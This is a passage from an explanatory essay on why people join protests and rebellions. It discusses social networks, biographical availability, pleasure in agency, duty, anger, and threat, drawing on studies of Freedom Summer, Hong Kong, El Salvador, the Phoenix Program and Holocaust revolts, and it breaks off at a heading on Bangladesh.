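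Lohmann's and Kuran's accounts also differ on what happens when a crowd is large but smaller than people expected. If Lohmann is right, such a crowd should weaken the movement, whereas Kuran's worker would still find safety in it. Testing this would require a record of how many people Leipzigers expected each Monday and a better count of how many came than the activists' guesses. A fair test of Opp's explanation would also need people's estimates of their own influence, made before they marched.

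The effect of earlier contacts among dissidents is easier to test, because those contacts left records. Steinert and Dworschak (2022), in *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization*, found that protest in 1989 was more likely in places where the state had imprisoned more people for political reasons. They suggest that prisoners had formed networks and gained the standing to lead others. *Diffuse Social Movement Organizations as Focal Points for Novel Demands Under Repression* (2025) found that protesters were more likely to take up the demand for German reunification in places where New Forum had started early. Loose organisations may therefore have influenced what people marched for, even if they did not organise the marches. Neither study shows who persuaded whom to go. Opp and his colleagues acknowledged that finding this out would have required a study of how friends and relatives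 encouraged one another, which they could not afford.

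## Friends, organisations and free time

Many people hear about a protest from someone they know, and go or stay at home together. This conflicts with the fifth premise, that each person decides alone. Walgrave and Wouters (2014), in *The missing link in the diffusion of protest*, point out that people often do what an acquaintance asks because they value the relationship. Opp and Gern found that people in Leipzig who reported having more friends critical of the regime were more likely to join the demonstrations, although Opp and his colleagues could not trace who persuaded whom.

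### Recruiting whole groups

In 1973 the sociologist Anthony Oberschall argued that movements grow mainly by recruiting people who are already organised, rather than isolated individuals. Bloc recruitment means recruiting an existing group, such as a church, union branch or village, as a whole.

Suppose an organiser wants 1,000 people to march. She has to persuade each of them if they are strangers, but may need to persuade only 50 leaders if they belong to 50 choirs, clubs and union branches with 20 members each. Members also find it harder to stay away unnoticed, because the other 19 people in their group will see that they are missing. When the police were holding back, the shopkeeper expected to lose about 210 by marching. She will go if disappointing her choir would be worse than that.

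Olson had allowed for this possibility, since he thought a large group could benefit from social pressure if it was a federation of small ones. Bloc recruitment also offers an answer to Elster's objection that selective incentives require a group that already exists. The choir had formed to sing, and its members already cared what the others thought of them.

The choirs still have a collective action problem, because each leader may prefer to let the other 49 groups take the risk. The choir's disappointment is also a small penalty compared with the 8,500 the shopkeeper expected to lose in an armed uprising. But friends can also influence one another without penalties. *The Structure and Dynamics of Movement Participation* (1997) sets out a model in which people who depend on one another can start a cascade of activism without any selective incentives.

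Neighbours can act as a bloc even in war. In 1871 the Paris Commune, a revolutionary government, held the French capital for two months before the army retook it. *How Protesting Depends on Peers* (Biggs, 2016) cites a 1991 study by the sociologist Roger Gould, who found that volunteer battalions that recruited from the same parts of the city tended to resist to a similar degree. A man who deserted the barricades would have had to face neighbours who had stayed. But neighbours often have similar work and grievances too, which might also explain the pattern, and a comparison of battalions cannot explain why some men fought and their neighbours did not.

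### Volunteers and no-shows in Mississippi

The best-known study of individual recruits concerns Freedom Summer, a 1964 project that brought mostly white students from universities in other states to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach in summer schools. The work was dangerous, and members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three of the project's workers in June.

In 1986, the sociologist Doug McAdam used surviving application forms from the Freedom Summer project to compare 720 people who went to Mississippi with 241 who were accepted but never turned up. The main differences were that those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work before, and had more and closer ties to other participants.

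In *Freedom Summer* (1988), McAdam wrote that the volunteers were "not appreciably more committed" to the cause than the no-shows but were better placed to act on their commitment (reproduced in Milan 2017, *Activism and social linkages*). A quarter of the people who had volunteered for a dangerous cause backed out, and their friends and memberships were better predictors of who would do so than their beliefs were. This counts against explanations that rest entirely on conviction.

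The forms recorded these ties before the summer, so going to Mississippi cannot have created them. But earlier activism might have, since three quarters of the applicants had already taken part in the civil rights movement. The study therefore explains how people moved from ordinary activism to something much riskier, but it explains less about how they became activists.

McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen returned to the applications in 1993. They pointed out that people belong to several networks at once and can face conflicting pressures from them. A student's room-mate may be going to Mississippi while her parents beg her to stay at home, so counting only her activist friends is misleading. They also found, in Biggs's summary, that students were more likely to go if they both belonged to an organisation and described themselves in a way that matched it, like a church member who gave Christian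 reasons for applying. Such a student would find it harder to withdraw because that would contradict what she had told her church and herself about who she was.

### Free time

McAdam also introduced the idea of biographical availability, meaning freedom from the job, family and other ties that make activism costly. The shopkeeper loses a week's earnings if she closes her shop to join a protest camp, while a student on holiday loses very little. If she has children, her arrest would hurt them too. Her ties therefore raise both *C*, the cost of taking part, and *F*, the punishment if the movement fails. This explanation is compatible with all five premises and predicts that people with less to lose will join first.

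The evidence from Freedom Summer went against the prediction. Married applicants and those with full-time jobs were more likely to go than the others, and applicants over 22 were more likely to go than those aged 18 to 21. *A two-stage model for a two-stage process* (Beyerlein and Hipp, 2006) reviews several later studies with similar results. For example, among Americans who applied to help with the harvest in Nicaragua, those with the least flexible jobs were more likely to make the trip. Other studies found no relationship.

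Beyerlein and Hipp noticed that all of these studies had sampled people who had already applied or joined. They suspected that jobs and families had kept others from volunteering, and tested this with a 1996 survey of 1,332 American adults. Respondents said whether they would join a march against a government action they strongly opposed, and whether they had joined one in the past five years. Married people were about 40 per cent less willing than single people, and people with jobs were less willing than students. Once Beyerlein and Hipp allowed for willingness, neither marriage nor employment affected whether people had protested.

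A made-up example shows how constraints can reduce participation and yet appear to increase it. Suppose 40 of 100 single students apply to a project, 20 of them very keen and 20 mildly keen. Only 10 of 100 married workers apply, all of them very keen, because nobody less keen would risk a job for it. If 90 per cent of the very keen applicants and 60 per cent of the mildly keen ones go, then 30 of the 40 students go (75 per cent), compared with 9 of the 10 workers (90 per cent). A researcher who studied only the applicants would conclude that jobs and marriage encourage activism, although more than three times as many students as workers went. McAdam's figures fit this pattern, since his applicants were considerably freer of such ties than Americans in general.

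Some of the survey's findings don't support the theory. Willingness to protest peaked at about age 44, when many people are busy with careers and children, and people with more children between 6 and 12 were more willing to protest. The survey also compared people's present circumstances with what they had done over the previous five years, so some who marched while single may have married since.

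Free time leaves most of the variation unexplained. Only 23 per cent of the people who said they would definitely protest had done so in the previous five years.

### Do activists just choose activist friends?

Committed people tend to seek each other out, so a feminist who goes to a march with feminist friends might have gone without them. Surveys of recruitment have the same problem. According to Biggs, being asked to protest multiplies a person's odds of protesting by eleven in the United States, but recruiters ask people they expect to say yes.

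Biggs tried to separate influence from choice by following American students through the protests of the late 1960s. In 1967, before classes began, new students estimated their chances of taking part in a protest at college. By early 1970, 45 per cent of those he followed had protested. He compared 11,355 students at 171 colleges, allowing for each student's estimate and more than thirty other characteristics. A typical student had a 32 per cent probability of protesting at a college where 15 per cent of the other new students had seen at least some chance that they would protest, and a 47 per cent probability at a college where half had.

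Two further checks make it unlikely that students had chosen colleges to suit their politics. The effect was at least as strong among students who had expected not to protest, who presumably had not picked a college for its demonstrations. It was absent among those who had moved to another college, although they had chosen their first college in the same way as everyone else. Biggs accepts that he cannot rule out some unmeasured difference between the students at different colleges. Also, only 40 per cent of those contacted for the second survey replied.

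Random assignment deals with the objection more directly. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2019) offered randomly chosen students in Hong Kong HK$350 to spend five minutes helping to estimate the crowd size at the 1 July 2017 march. They offered some of the other students the same amount to visit a metro station the following weekend, to separate the effect of the march from the effect of the money. The analysis covers 849 students.

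The offer raised attendance at the march by about 10 percentage points, from a base of 1 or 2 per cent. A year later nobody received an offer, but the students who had been eligible in 2017 were still about 5 points more likely to march. If the offer affected later attendance only by getting students to the first march, roughly half of those it brought out came back.

To find out why, Bursztyn and colleagues had varied how many students in the same subject and year received the offer. The number made no difference in 2017. In 2018 the lasting effect appeared mainly in groups where half or three quarters of the participants had received the offer. Students who had received it in those groups were also more likely to say they had formed stronger friendships with politically engaged people. By then their political views hardly differed from those of students who had received no offer, and they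 were no more likely to plan to march, but they seem to have been better at carrying out their plans. Among students who intended to go in 2018, 35 per cent of those with the earlier offer went, compared with fewer than 20 per cent of the others, though this gap could be due to chance.

This is good evidence that going to one protest can lead to another, and that who one goes with matters. It contradicts the idea that each student decided alone. The evidence about friendship is weaker, because the researchers assigned the offers at random but not the friendships, and they asked about friendships only after the 2018 march, which may have strengthened some of them. The numbers are also small. About 380 students received the offer, so an increase of 5 percentage points is about 19 extra marchers.

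In the earlier Hong Kong experiment, students who expected a larger turnout were less likely to march. Bursztyn and colleagues think the results differ because the earlier experiment concerned a broad population and the later one concerned people the students knew. A friend who is going can make the day more enjoyable, arrange where to meet, and notice if the student doesn't come.

*Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) uses a natural experiment to test whether VK, Russia's largest online social network, contributed to the protests that broke out in many cities after the parliamentary election of December 2011. Discontented cities might have taken up the network faster, so comparing cities with more and fewer users would not answer the question. VK's founder, Pavel Durov, launched it in the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University,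 and cities that had sent students there in his time got a head start for reasons unrelated to their politics. The researchers compared these cities with others that had sent students to the same university several years earlier or later.

Enikolopov and colleagues found that a 10 per cent increase in VK's reach raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 per cent and the number of protesters by 19 per cent. Cities whose users were divided between VK and Facebook had fewer protests, which makes sense if people were using the sites to arrange to go together, because friends on different networks cannot easily make plans. Criticism of the government does not seem to explain the effect, since critical articles can circulate on two separate networks and VK increased support for the government. The effect appeared only once the network had reached a certain size.

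This design rules out the explanation that protest-prone cities adopted VK sooner. It does not show whether users responded to close friends, acquaintances or strangers, because the researchers compared cities rather than individuals.

Random assignment also produced a less encouraging result in a University of Wisconsin study that Biggs describes. Students assigned room-mates who liked to discuss politics joined more organisations than other students, but the study detected no effect on political participation, including protest. One talkative room-mate may influence a student much less than a whole circle of friends who are going to the same march.

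### Ties that keep people at home

A bloc can also decide not to go. If the shopkeeper's choir thinks the march is reckless, she risks its disapproval by joining. Biggs found that students inclined to protest were much less likely to do so at colleges where few others shared the inclination. More contact between people makes them more like one another, whichever way most of them lean, so it does not always lead to more protest.

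Researchers can miss this if they study only the people who took part. Histories of the civil rights movement often credit Black churches with mobilising their members, as in Montgomery. Yet Biggs's earlier research on Black students in the South found that those who joined the sit-ins against segregation went to church less often than those who did not. One congregation can give a movement a meeting place and many recruits while other congregations, or its own more cautious members, hold people back.

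Family and old friends may have a similar effect. In the college study, the odds of protesting were about a third lower for students who had stayed in their home state than for those who had moved away, even after Biggs controlled for the students' own forecasts. He suggests that those who stayed kept stronger ties to people outside the campus, but acknowledges that students willing to move to another state may just be more adventurous, which could also have led them to protest.

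## Moral and emotional reasons for taking part

Friends can persuade one another to join an afternoon's march, but such persuasion less easily explains why thousands of people would risk their lives. In El Salvador's civil war, which ended in 1992, soldiers and death squads killed peasants they suspected of helping the rebels. In *Insurgent Collective Action and Civil War in El Salvador*, Wood (2003) argued that many peasants helped the rebels anyway, mainly for moral and emotional reasons. If she is right, the fourth premise, that people weigh only their own gains and losses, is false for those peasants.

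### Land that anyone could farm

The rebels, a coalition of guerrilla groups known as the FMLN, fought a government long allied with the country's big landowners. Before the war, almost everyone in the town of Tierra Blanca worked on a single estate, where they walked past gun ports and a security post each morning. The owners fled as the violence grew. From about 1984, peasants who stayed in the contested areas could farm abandoned land whether or not they supported the rebels. About two-thirds of the peasants in the areas Wood studied did so without actively supporting the rebels.

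The other third took a serious risk for no extra land. The war killed more than 75,000 people in a country of five million. The human rights office of the Catholic archdiocese recorded 12,501 political murders in 1981, and 76 per cent of the victims whose occupation it knew were peasants or farm workers.

Wood interviewed supporters, non-supporters and commanders from both sides, and she rejected several other explanations. Class did not separate supporters from non-supporters, because people from the same range of poor households also joined government patrols or informed for the army. The rebels offered civilians very little early in the war. Close-knit villages could not have forced their members to take part, or rebelled to defend old rights as in Scott's moral economy, because the spread of coffee estates and the search for work had broken them up long before the 1970s.

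Some of the later participants had a material reason to take part. Wood's chronology of the war records an agreement in September 1991 that peasants occupying land would gain legal title to it. Both sides hurried to settle their supporters on the coast before the final peace agreement. Members of a cooperative had taken over the Tierra Blanca estate that May, when peace talks were already under way, so they may have hoped for a similar agreement. But the prospect of legal title cannot explain why peasants carried food to the guerrillas in the early 1980s, when nobody could have counted on such an agreement.

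### Pleasure in agency

A member of a land defence committee told Wood that he could not say whether the war would bring higher incomes, "but that we not be seen as slaves, that we've won." Wood heard similar statements repeatedly. She used the term "pleasure in agency" for the satisfaction of helping to make history, including the pride and self-respect people feel when they set out to change something and succeed.

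This pleasure depends on the movement's chance of success but not on how much any one person adds to that chance. A woman who made tortillas for the guerrillas might know they would have managed without her and still feel that the victory was partly hers. The motive is therefore compatible with the second premise, that one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference.

In the shopkeeper's calculation, pleasure in agency is a form of *R*, the private reward she receives if the movement succeeds. When the police were holding back, she expected to lose 210 by marching. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, her pride in a victory would have to be worth 1,050 to offset that loss. If the chance rises to 60 per cent, her expected loss falls to 130, and pride worth about 217 is enough. She therefore becomes more willing to march as more people join and success looks more likely.

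Wood concluded that many peasants were in an assurance game of this kind. She thought that for others, taking part was the better choice no matter how few people joined them. She compared them to the members of Olson's privileged groups who will provide a good on their own. A movement needs some people like this, because pleasure in agency gives people little reason to go first when victory is remote.

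Many of the peasants she quotes were speaking in 1992, after they had won land and a ceasefire. People can easily take pride in a struggle that turned out well, so these interviews are weaker evidence of what the same people expected to feel ten years earlier.

### Duty

Someone who acts from duty can take part without expecting to win. She marches because she thinks staying home would be wrong, and she may not enjoy marching. One cooperative member in Tierra Blanca told Wood it was unjust that "many people had died, yet the Palomos [the estate's owners] still received their rent". He seems to have felt that the living had a duty to those who had died.

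Some duties depend more on what a group can achieve. In *Inspiring Regime Change*, Morris and Shadmehr (2019) describe Timothy Feddersen and Alvaro Sandroni's theory of voting, in which people gain satisfaction from "doing the right thing". The right thing is to follow the rule that would produce the best overall result if everyone in their group followed it.

Suppose 100 villagers want to block a road and need 30 people to do it. The best rule is that the 30 with the least to lose should go. A young man without children ought to be there, but a widow with five children does nothing wrong by staying at home. On this theory, some sympathisers who do nothing are not shirking, and nobody has a duty to attempt something the whole group could not achieve together.

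The surveys in Peru and West Germany provide modest evidence at best that moral motives lead people to take part. But the German survey measured whether people felt good about standing up for their beliefs, which could miss those who felt obliged to take part but expected to hate it.

### Anger and moral shock

Anger can lead people to take a risk they would normally refuse. In *Emotions and the Microfoundations of the Arab Uprisings*, Pearlman (2013) asked what people do when resisting would fit their values but endanger them. Drawing on neuroscience, she argued that fear, sadness and shame make people pessimistic and unwilling to take risks, so they put security first, while anger, joy and pride make them more optimistic and more willing to take risks, so they put dignity first.

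Suppose the shopkeeper values marching at 150 as an assertion of her dignity. When she is calm, she expects to lose 210 by marching, so she stays at home. Then the police beat a neighbour's son. In her anger she puts the chance of success at 50 per cent instead of 20, which lowers her expected punishment from 160 to 100, and she gives that punishment only half its usual weight. The punishment now counts for 50, and the evening she gives up counts for another 50. The total of 100 is less than the 150 she still places on asserting her dignity, so she marches.

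Pearlman illustrated her argument with the 2011 uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt and the lack of one in Algeria. The comparison fits her theory, but it does not rule out an explanation based on weighing the risks. Algerians had lived through a civil war in the 1990s and had good reason to expect that a revolt would end badly. Joy and pride may also spread because a crowd has already formed, in which case they help explain how it grew but not how it began.

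Sociologists use the term "moral shock" for a sudden event that outrages people enough to make them act. In eastern Congo, an attack on someone in a man's household more than doubled his chance of belonging to a militia in a given year. This shows that an outrage can make people fight, but not whether anger made the risk seem smaller or revenge seem worth it.

### Belonging to a group

People who identify with a group feel its victories and humiliations as their own. If they let the group down, they will feel that they have betrayed it even if nobody finds out, which makes identification different from pressure from neighbours. This may be why Freedom Summer applicants were more likely to go to Mississippi if they described themselves in terms that matched an organisation they belonged to.

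In El Salvador, shared identity seems to have been mostly a result of the struggle. The Jesuit sociologist Segundo Montes surveyed the rural poor in 1973 and described them as resigned to poverty and respectful of authority. By 1992, cooperative members had taken over estates and were drawing maps of them for Wood. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Insurgent motivations in El Salvador, 1987-96*, she wrote that occupying property allowed people "to assert a new identity of social equality".

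Something similar may have happened in the American Revolution. The historian Robert Middlekauff wrote that by the winter of 1779–80 the soldiers of the Continental Army were starting to believe they could depend only on themselves, and had come to see themselves as martyrs to the cause. An identity that forms during service can explain why soldiers keep fighting, but they must have had some other reason to enlist.

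### How a leader can use honour

Economists have built some of these motives into formal models. In a later version of their paper, Morris and Shadmehr (2023) assume that people take part for pleasure in agency and that a leader can influence how much of it each level of effort brings. For example, a speech might persuade people that a month in the militia is far more honourable than a week. Each citizen then chooses the effort *e* that maximises

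*sB*(*e*) − *C*(*e*)

*B*(*e*) is the pride a participant will feel if the revolt succeeds, *s* is her estimate of the chance that it will, and *C*(*e*) is the cost of her effort, including the risk of repression. The leader's charisma and the society's culture set an upper limit on *B*(*e*).

Suppose the greatest honour a leader can confer is worth 100 to each of 100 citizens, and each day of service is a burden of 10 on the same scale. If she praises every contribution equally, everyone will do the minimum, so she reserves the honour for people who serve a required number of days. When the government is at the threshold between surviving and falling, the model implies that citizens' estimates of the chance of success are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent.

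| Days required for the honour | Lowest estimate of success at which people join | Number who join | Total days served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 80 | 160 |
| 5 | 50% | 50 | 250 |
| 8 | 80% | 20 | 160 |

She does best by asking for five days. If she asked for more, she would lose too many of the doubtful, and if she asked for less, the confident would do less than they were willing to. She cannot ask the most confident for more because she does not know who they are.

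If each extra day of effort is harder to give than the last, the leader should offer a scale of honours that rises with effort. Everyone who thinks success at least as likely as failure then makes the same maximum effort, and less confident people do less or nothing. Morris and Shadmehr identify those who make the maximum effort with the vanguard that appears in many revolutions. They also find that a revolt is less likely to succeed when potential rebels differ more in how strongly the leader can motivate them, since the same scale has to suit them all.

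George Washington's appeals resemble this scheme. He presented serving for a few weeks as more honourable than serving for a few days, and suggested that people who would not fight could give cattle or at least refuse to sell to the enemy. He also doubted that honour was enough when success was "very doubtful". After his victory at Trenton, recruitment improved, and a loyalist wrote in his diary that people who had given up the cause were now "liberty mad again". Morris and Shadmehr call this the Lost Cause Principle, meaning that psychological rewards cannot sustain a movement that people think will lose.

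These examples illustrate the model but do not test it. Nobody has measured how much honour a leader can confer, so the model is open to Barry's objection to theories like Silver's psychic income, that enough unmeasured satisfaction can explain anything. But the model does make predictions that could prove false. If people in a movement contribute just as much when they think it is losing, pleasure in agency cannot be their main motive.

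### Is a moral motive another selective incentive?

Pleasure in agency appears to fit the definition of a selective incentive, because it is private and only people who take part get it. Morris and Shadmehr describe inspiration as an exchange in which a leader gives psychological rewards in return for effort. These rewards also avoid the expense that Oliver identified, because one rebel's pride does not leave less for the others. On this view, the fourth premise can stand, but the first fails because people who stay out miss part of the benefit.

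One argument against treating pride in taking part as a selective incentive is that it depends on caring about something besides oneself. A mercenary who did not care whether peasants were free would feel no pride in freeing them. An organiser also cannot withhold the feeling from someone who helped in secret, or give it to someone who only pretended to help. Duty fits the definition of a selective incentive even less well. A man may dread a march and feel no better for having gone. He might have felt guilty if he had stayed at home, but only because he already believed he ought to go.

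One way to test these views is to see whether people still act when nobody can observe or reward them. If villagers could leave food for the guerrillas at night without the guerrillas or neighbours knowing who left it, those who want payment or approval should leave less than in daylight, while those moved by conviction should leave about as much. Much of the support in El Salvador was hidden from the army but not from the guerrillas who received it, so it does not separate these motives. Laboratory players who pay to punish free riders in the last round of a game provide a closer test, because they can expect no return.

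A change in the odds of success might help distinguish duty from pride. If the cause starts to look hopeless, people who want a share in victory should leave, and people who feel bound to resist should stay. The recruits who came forward after Trenton look more like people who wanted a share in victory, although the American success there had also made them less likely to be captured. Knowing whether people took part in secret cannot distinguish the two motives, since people can be proud of something that nobody else knows about.

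If people help in secret, whether to call their motive a selective incentive is partly a matter of definition. But who controls the reward still matters. Lichbach warned that a government can usually outbid a movement that relies on material benefits. It would find it much harder to offer its opponents a substitute for the pride of bringing it down.

### Why most sympathisers stay at home

Moral convictions usually change slowly, so they do not explain the timing of rebellion well. The rural poor of El Salvador had put up with injustice for decades before the protests of the 1970s. Participation also varied with the level of danger. Wood's interviewees may have cared most about dignity, but she found that land occupations and other joint action spread again across most of the areas she studied as state terror decreased.

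Anger can explain timing better because it can rise overnight. Silvana Toska, a political scientist interviewed in Davidson College's *Anatomy of Unrest A Conversation on the Sparks That Light Revolutionary Flame* (2026), goes further and argues that emotions, rather than economic or structural factors, determine how large revolutionary movements become and how they end. Her claim about how they end is hard to accept, because the outcome may depend on whether an army obeys an order to shoot. Outrages are also common under harsh governments, and most do not start an uprising.

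Shared emotions also do not explain why people in the same place behave differently. In *Hot contention, cool abstention*, Dornschneider (2021) similarly criticizes research on the Arab Spring that concentrates on governments, opposition groups and grievances. In El Salvador, the two-thirds who did not actively support the rebels had lived under the same landlords and violence as the third who did. Some of those who stayed out presumably wanted the rebels to win.

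People may decide whether to take part partly by weighing their convictions against the risk. While deciding whether to join Freedom Summer, one young man estimated in his journal that his chance of being killed was about 2 per cent. Two people with equally strong convictions could make the same estimate and choose differently because one of them had children.

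## When staying out is also dangerous: threat and opportunity

The young man who put his chance of dying in Mississippi at 2 per cent could have avoided the danger by staying at home, but a villager in a civil war may not have that choice. If soldiers kill people in her district whether or not those people have helped the rebels, the third premise, that joining harms a person more than staying out, may be false for her.

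### Two reasons to act now

Sociologists who study protest distinguish opportunity, a better chance of success, from threat, the harm people expect to suffer if they do nothing. The two can grow together. *Threat (and Opportunity)* (Goldstone and Tilly, 2001) uses South Africa in the 1980s as an example. Black trade unions had become legal and foreign support was increasing, while local councils were raising rents and evicting people who could not pay. In 1985 the government declared a state of emergency and detained thousands of activists without trial, yet Black mobilisation accelerated.

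In the shopkeeper's calculation, an opportunity raises *s*, the probability of success. If the armed uprising's chance of success rises from 20 to 60 per cent, her expected punishment falls from 8,000 to 4,000. With the 500 for effort included, she still expects to lose 4,500 by joining.

The effect of a threat depends on whether she can escape it by joining. Suppose the government plans to demolish the whole town, which would cost her 50,000, and only a successful uprising can stop it. This doubles *V*, the value of success to her, to 100,000. But her shop will also be saved if her neighbours win without her. Since she has a one in a million chance of deciding the outcome, her expected public benefit from joining rises only from 0.05 to 0.10.

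Now suppose that soldiers are raiding the town and that she can expect harm worth 12,000 if she stays. *C* is the cost of taking part compared with staying at home, so any harm she avoids by joining is subtracted from it. Suppose also, as in the table, that rebels with good hiding places can reduce this harm to 2,000 if she joins them.

| Situation | Expected loss at home | Expected loss as a rebel |
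|---|---|---|
| Government harms only rebels | 0 | 8,500 |
| Government raids the town, and rebels can hide recruits | 12,000 | 10,500 |
| Government raids the town, and rebels cannot hide recruits | 12,000 | 20,500 |

She joins only in the second case, and she would do so even if she did not care who won.

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in 1978 that a threat tends to produce more collective action than an opportunity of the same size. Almeida (2019), in *The Role of Threat in Collective Action*, reports a later explanation, that possible losses motivate people more than possible gains. For a shared danger like the demolition, this stronger motivation only raises *V*, which hardly affects the shopkeeper's decision.

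Almeida identifies four main kinds of threat in research on protest: economic problems, damage to health or the environment, the loss of rights, and state repression. Many of these threats harm activists and bystanders alike. A factory that poisons a river endangers everyone who drinks from it, and if a campaign closes the factory, they all benefit, whether or not they joined it. Such threats may explain why people want to act, but they don't solve the free-rider problem.

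Threats are also more likely to lead to protest where people are already organised. In 2006, a bill in the US Congress threatened undocumented immigrants with harsher criminal treatment, and opponents demonstrated in hundreds of cities and towns. Almeida cites a study of four low-income Californian cities, which found that protest lasted much longer where activists already had dense networks. He made a similar argument about El Salvador in 2003. Unions and peasant groups formed there while the military government tolerated them, and later repression pushed many of them towards revolution.

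### Why civilians may be easier targets

Kalyvas and Kocher (2007) present the main challenge to the third premise in *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?* They argue that researchers have assumed, without checking, that staying out of a civil war is fairly safe. Guerrillas hide among civilians, so soldiers who cannot tell them apart may attack a whole village, or all its young men. Guerrillas also have lookouts, bunkers and escape routes, which most civilians lack.

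A Greek villager recalled that when German troops raided his village during the Second World War, they caught the men who had nothing to do with the partisans. Those who did had been sleeping outside the village. In another case, a man warned several suspected communists that a raid was coming. The active communists escaped, but one man who had left the party saw no reason to run, and the Germans executed him.

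Rebels who can protect people can also choose whom to protect. Kalyvas and Kocher call this protection a club good, meaning a benefit that a group can keep for its members. The Viet Cong, the communist-led insurgents in South Vietnam, forced people who evaded rebel taxes to stay in hamlets that the government was shelling. The shelling thus served as a selective incentive to pay rebel taxes.

### The Phoenix files

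Kalyvas and Kocher looked for systematic evidence in the records of the Phoenix Program, which the United States and South Vietnam ran to identify secret members of the Viet Cong and capture or kill them. Its database names more than 73,000 suspects. From 1971 it labelled a suspect "confirmed" if three independent sources or one irrefutable source had identified them. The table shows what had happened to the suspects in each category by the time the database closed.

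| Outcome | Confirmed (8,079 people) | Unconfirmed (50,889 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | 4.5% | 20.3% |
| Captured | 1.4% | 32.2% |
| Defected | 0.2% | 15.3% |
| Still at large | 93.9% | 32.1% |

The people with the least evidence against them appear to have been more than four times as likely to die. Kalyvas and Kocher inferred that most confirmed suspects were real agents who knew how to escape, while many unconfirmed suspects were innocent and easy to find. They estimated that the program killed or captured at least 38 innocent people for every real agent. For deaths alone, their lowest estimate was 4.7 innocent people per agent. These ratios depend on the assumption that confirmed and unconfirmed suspects met different fates because the two groups contained different proportions of agents and innocents.

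Douglass (2015), in *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence*, found a more basic problem with the database, which combines two kinds of record. Officials filled in one form for suspects still at large and another for people who had already defected or been killed or captured. Only the first form included the question about confirmation. When technicians later converted the files to a modern format, the blanks became "No", so all 48,074 people entered on the second form appeared unconfirmed.

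Suppose the police open files on 100 suspects at large and mark 30 of them as confirmed. They then add 200 people already caught, using a form that does not ask about confirmation. If every blank counts as a "no", all 30 confirmed suspects are free, while 200 of the 270 unconfirmed ones have been caught. Having little evidence against you then looks very dangerous, even though nobody recorded how strong the evidence was against the people who were caught.

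Kalyvas and Kocher considered whether suspects were confirmed only because they survived long enough for evidence to accumulate, and gave reasons to doubt it, but their checks do not account for missing answers. One of their findings also fits Douglass's explanation. The files gave a current address for nearly 64 per cent of confirmed suspects but for less than 1 per cent of the others. Kalyvas and Kocher took this as a sign that officials had tried harder to catch confirmed suspects, but Douglass found that officials normally recorded addresses, too, only for suspects at large.

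The Phoenix comparison therefore cannot show that innocent people were in more danger than rebels. Even with perfect records, it would have covered only suspects, and Kalyvas and Kocher acknowledged that they could not infer from it who was safer in the population as a whole. Douglass concluded that the program posed a credible risk to rebels who might otherwise have operated openly and to civilians thinking of joining them.

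Other evidence also indicates that indiscriminate violence helped the Viet Cong. Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, used data on the smallest population units at several points in time and found that bombing civilians shifted control towards the insurgents. This result is about who controlled a place, so it does not show whether anyone joined the rebels for safety. Control may have shifted because people joined out of anger or because government supporters fled.

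### Deaths in the Argolid

In the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, Kalyvas and Kocher could compare the death rates of fighters with those of the whole population. Between September 1943 and September 1944, communist-led partisans there fought German troops and Greek militias that supported the occupation. The two sides killed about 4.8 per cent of civilian men of military age. Of roughly 500 local partisans, 20 died in action (4 per cent), as did 14 of about 300 militiamen (4.7 per cent).

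Staying out was clearly not safe, but the figures do not establish that joining was safer. If partisans had died at the same rate as civilian men, they would have lost 24 men instead of 20. A difference of four deaths could easily be due to chance, and the size of the partisan force is an estimate. The article's figure of 0.25 per cent for combatants is their deaths divided by the number of all men of military age, so it does not measure the risk of fighting. On the other hand, the count leaves out the hundreds of civilians the Germans imprisoned or deported for forced labour.

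The Germans and the militias killed 2.35 per cent of civilian men of military age, and the partisans killed about as many. Joining the partisans looks no more dangerous than staying out only because the partisans killed civilians too, and a recruit could presumably expect to escape most of that violence. About two-thirds of the partisans' killings targeted particular people, often because neighbours with private grudges had denounced them.

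### Why everyone does not join

Even when staying out is dangerous, whole villages may not join the rebels. Kalyvas and Kocher argue that guerrillas often lack the food and weapons to take more recruits, and may turn away people who want protection without fighting. The writer Primo Levi, who helped start a partisan band in Italy, remembered it being swamped by people looking for a hiding place, a fire or a pair of shoes. Danger at home had brought them to the partisans, but it gave them no reason to take risks once they arrived. The free-rider problem can therefore reappear inside the rebel group.

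Where rebels are too weak to protect anyone, civilians may flee, as they did in Darfur, or side with the government, as some did in Guatemala and Peru. Kalyvas and Kocher do not claim that staying out is always as dangerous as joining. Some recruits did join to survive, including a significant number of women in El Salvador fleeing the army's scorched-earth campaign. But only 3 to 10 per cent of the former fighters surveyed in Colombia and eastern Congo gave their own protection as a reason for joining.

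### When death seems certain

Staying out has no advantage for people who will be killed whatever they do. Jews during the Holocaust were close to this extreme, and the sociologists Rachel Einwohner and Thomas Maher have studied their resistance.

In the summer of 1942 the Germans deported more than 250,000 people from the Warsaw ghetto to the Treblinka death camp. Many residents had hoped that the deportees were being sent to work. By April 1943 most of those who remained no longer believed this, and the main uprising began when German forces entered the ghetto to deport them too. The fighters had almost no chance of military victory, so better odds of success cannot explain their decision. Punishment deterred them less because they expected to die anyway, and dying with dignity could then be reason enough to fight.

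Even so, only several hundred people fought, while most of the tens of thousands of others hid in bunkers. Weapons were extremely scarce, and hiding still offered some hope of survival. A threat can remove the reason to stay out without giving people the means to resist.

Whether prisoners in the death camps revolted depended heavily on what they expected to happen to them. Prisoners revolted at Treblinka in August 1943 and at Sobibor that October. At Auschwitz, where some prisoners could hope to survive as labourers, there was no general revolt. The prisoners who revolted there in October 1944 were members of the *Sonderkommando*, whom the Germans forced to work in the gas chambers and crematoria. They had seen the killing and had good reason to think they would be killed next.

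The revolt at Sobibor was also a mass escape, and about 300 prisoners got out. Prisoners who stayed behind did not share the benefit of escape, so the first premise failed along with the third. The organisers still had a collective action problem, because they had to kill guards before anyone could run, and the prisoners who killed them took an extra risk for the rest.

### Bangladesh in 2024

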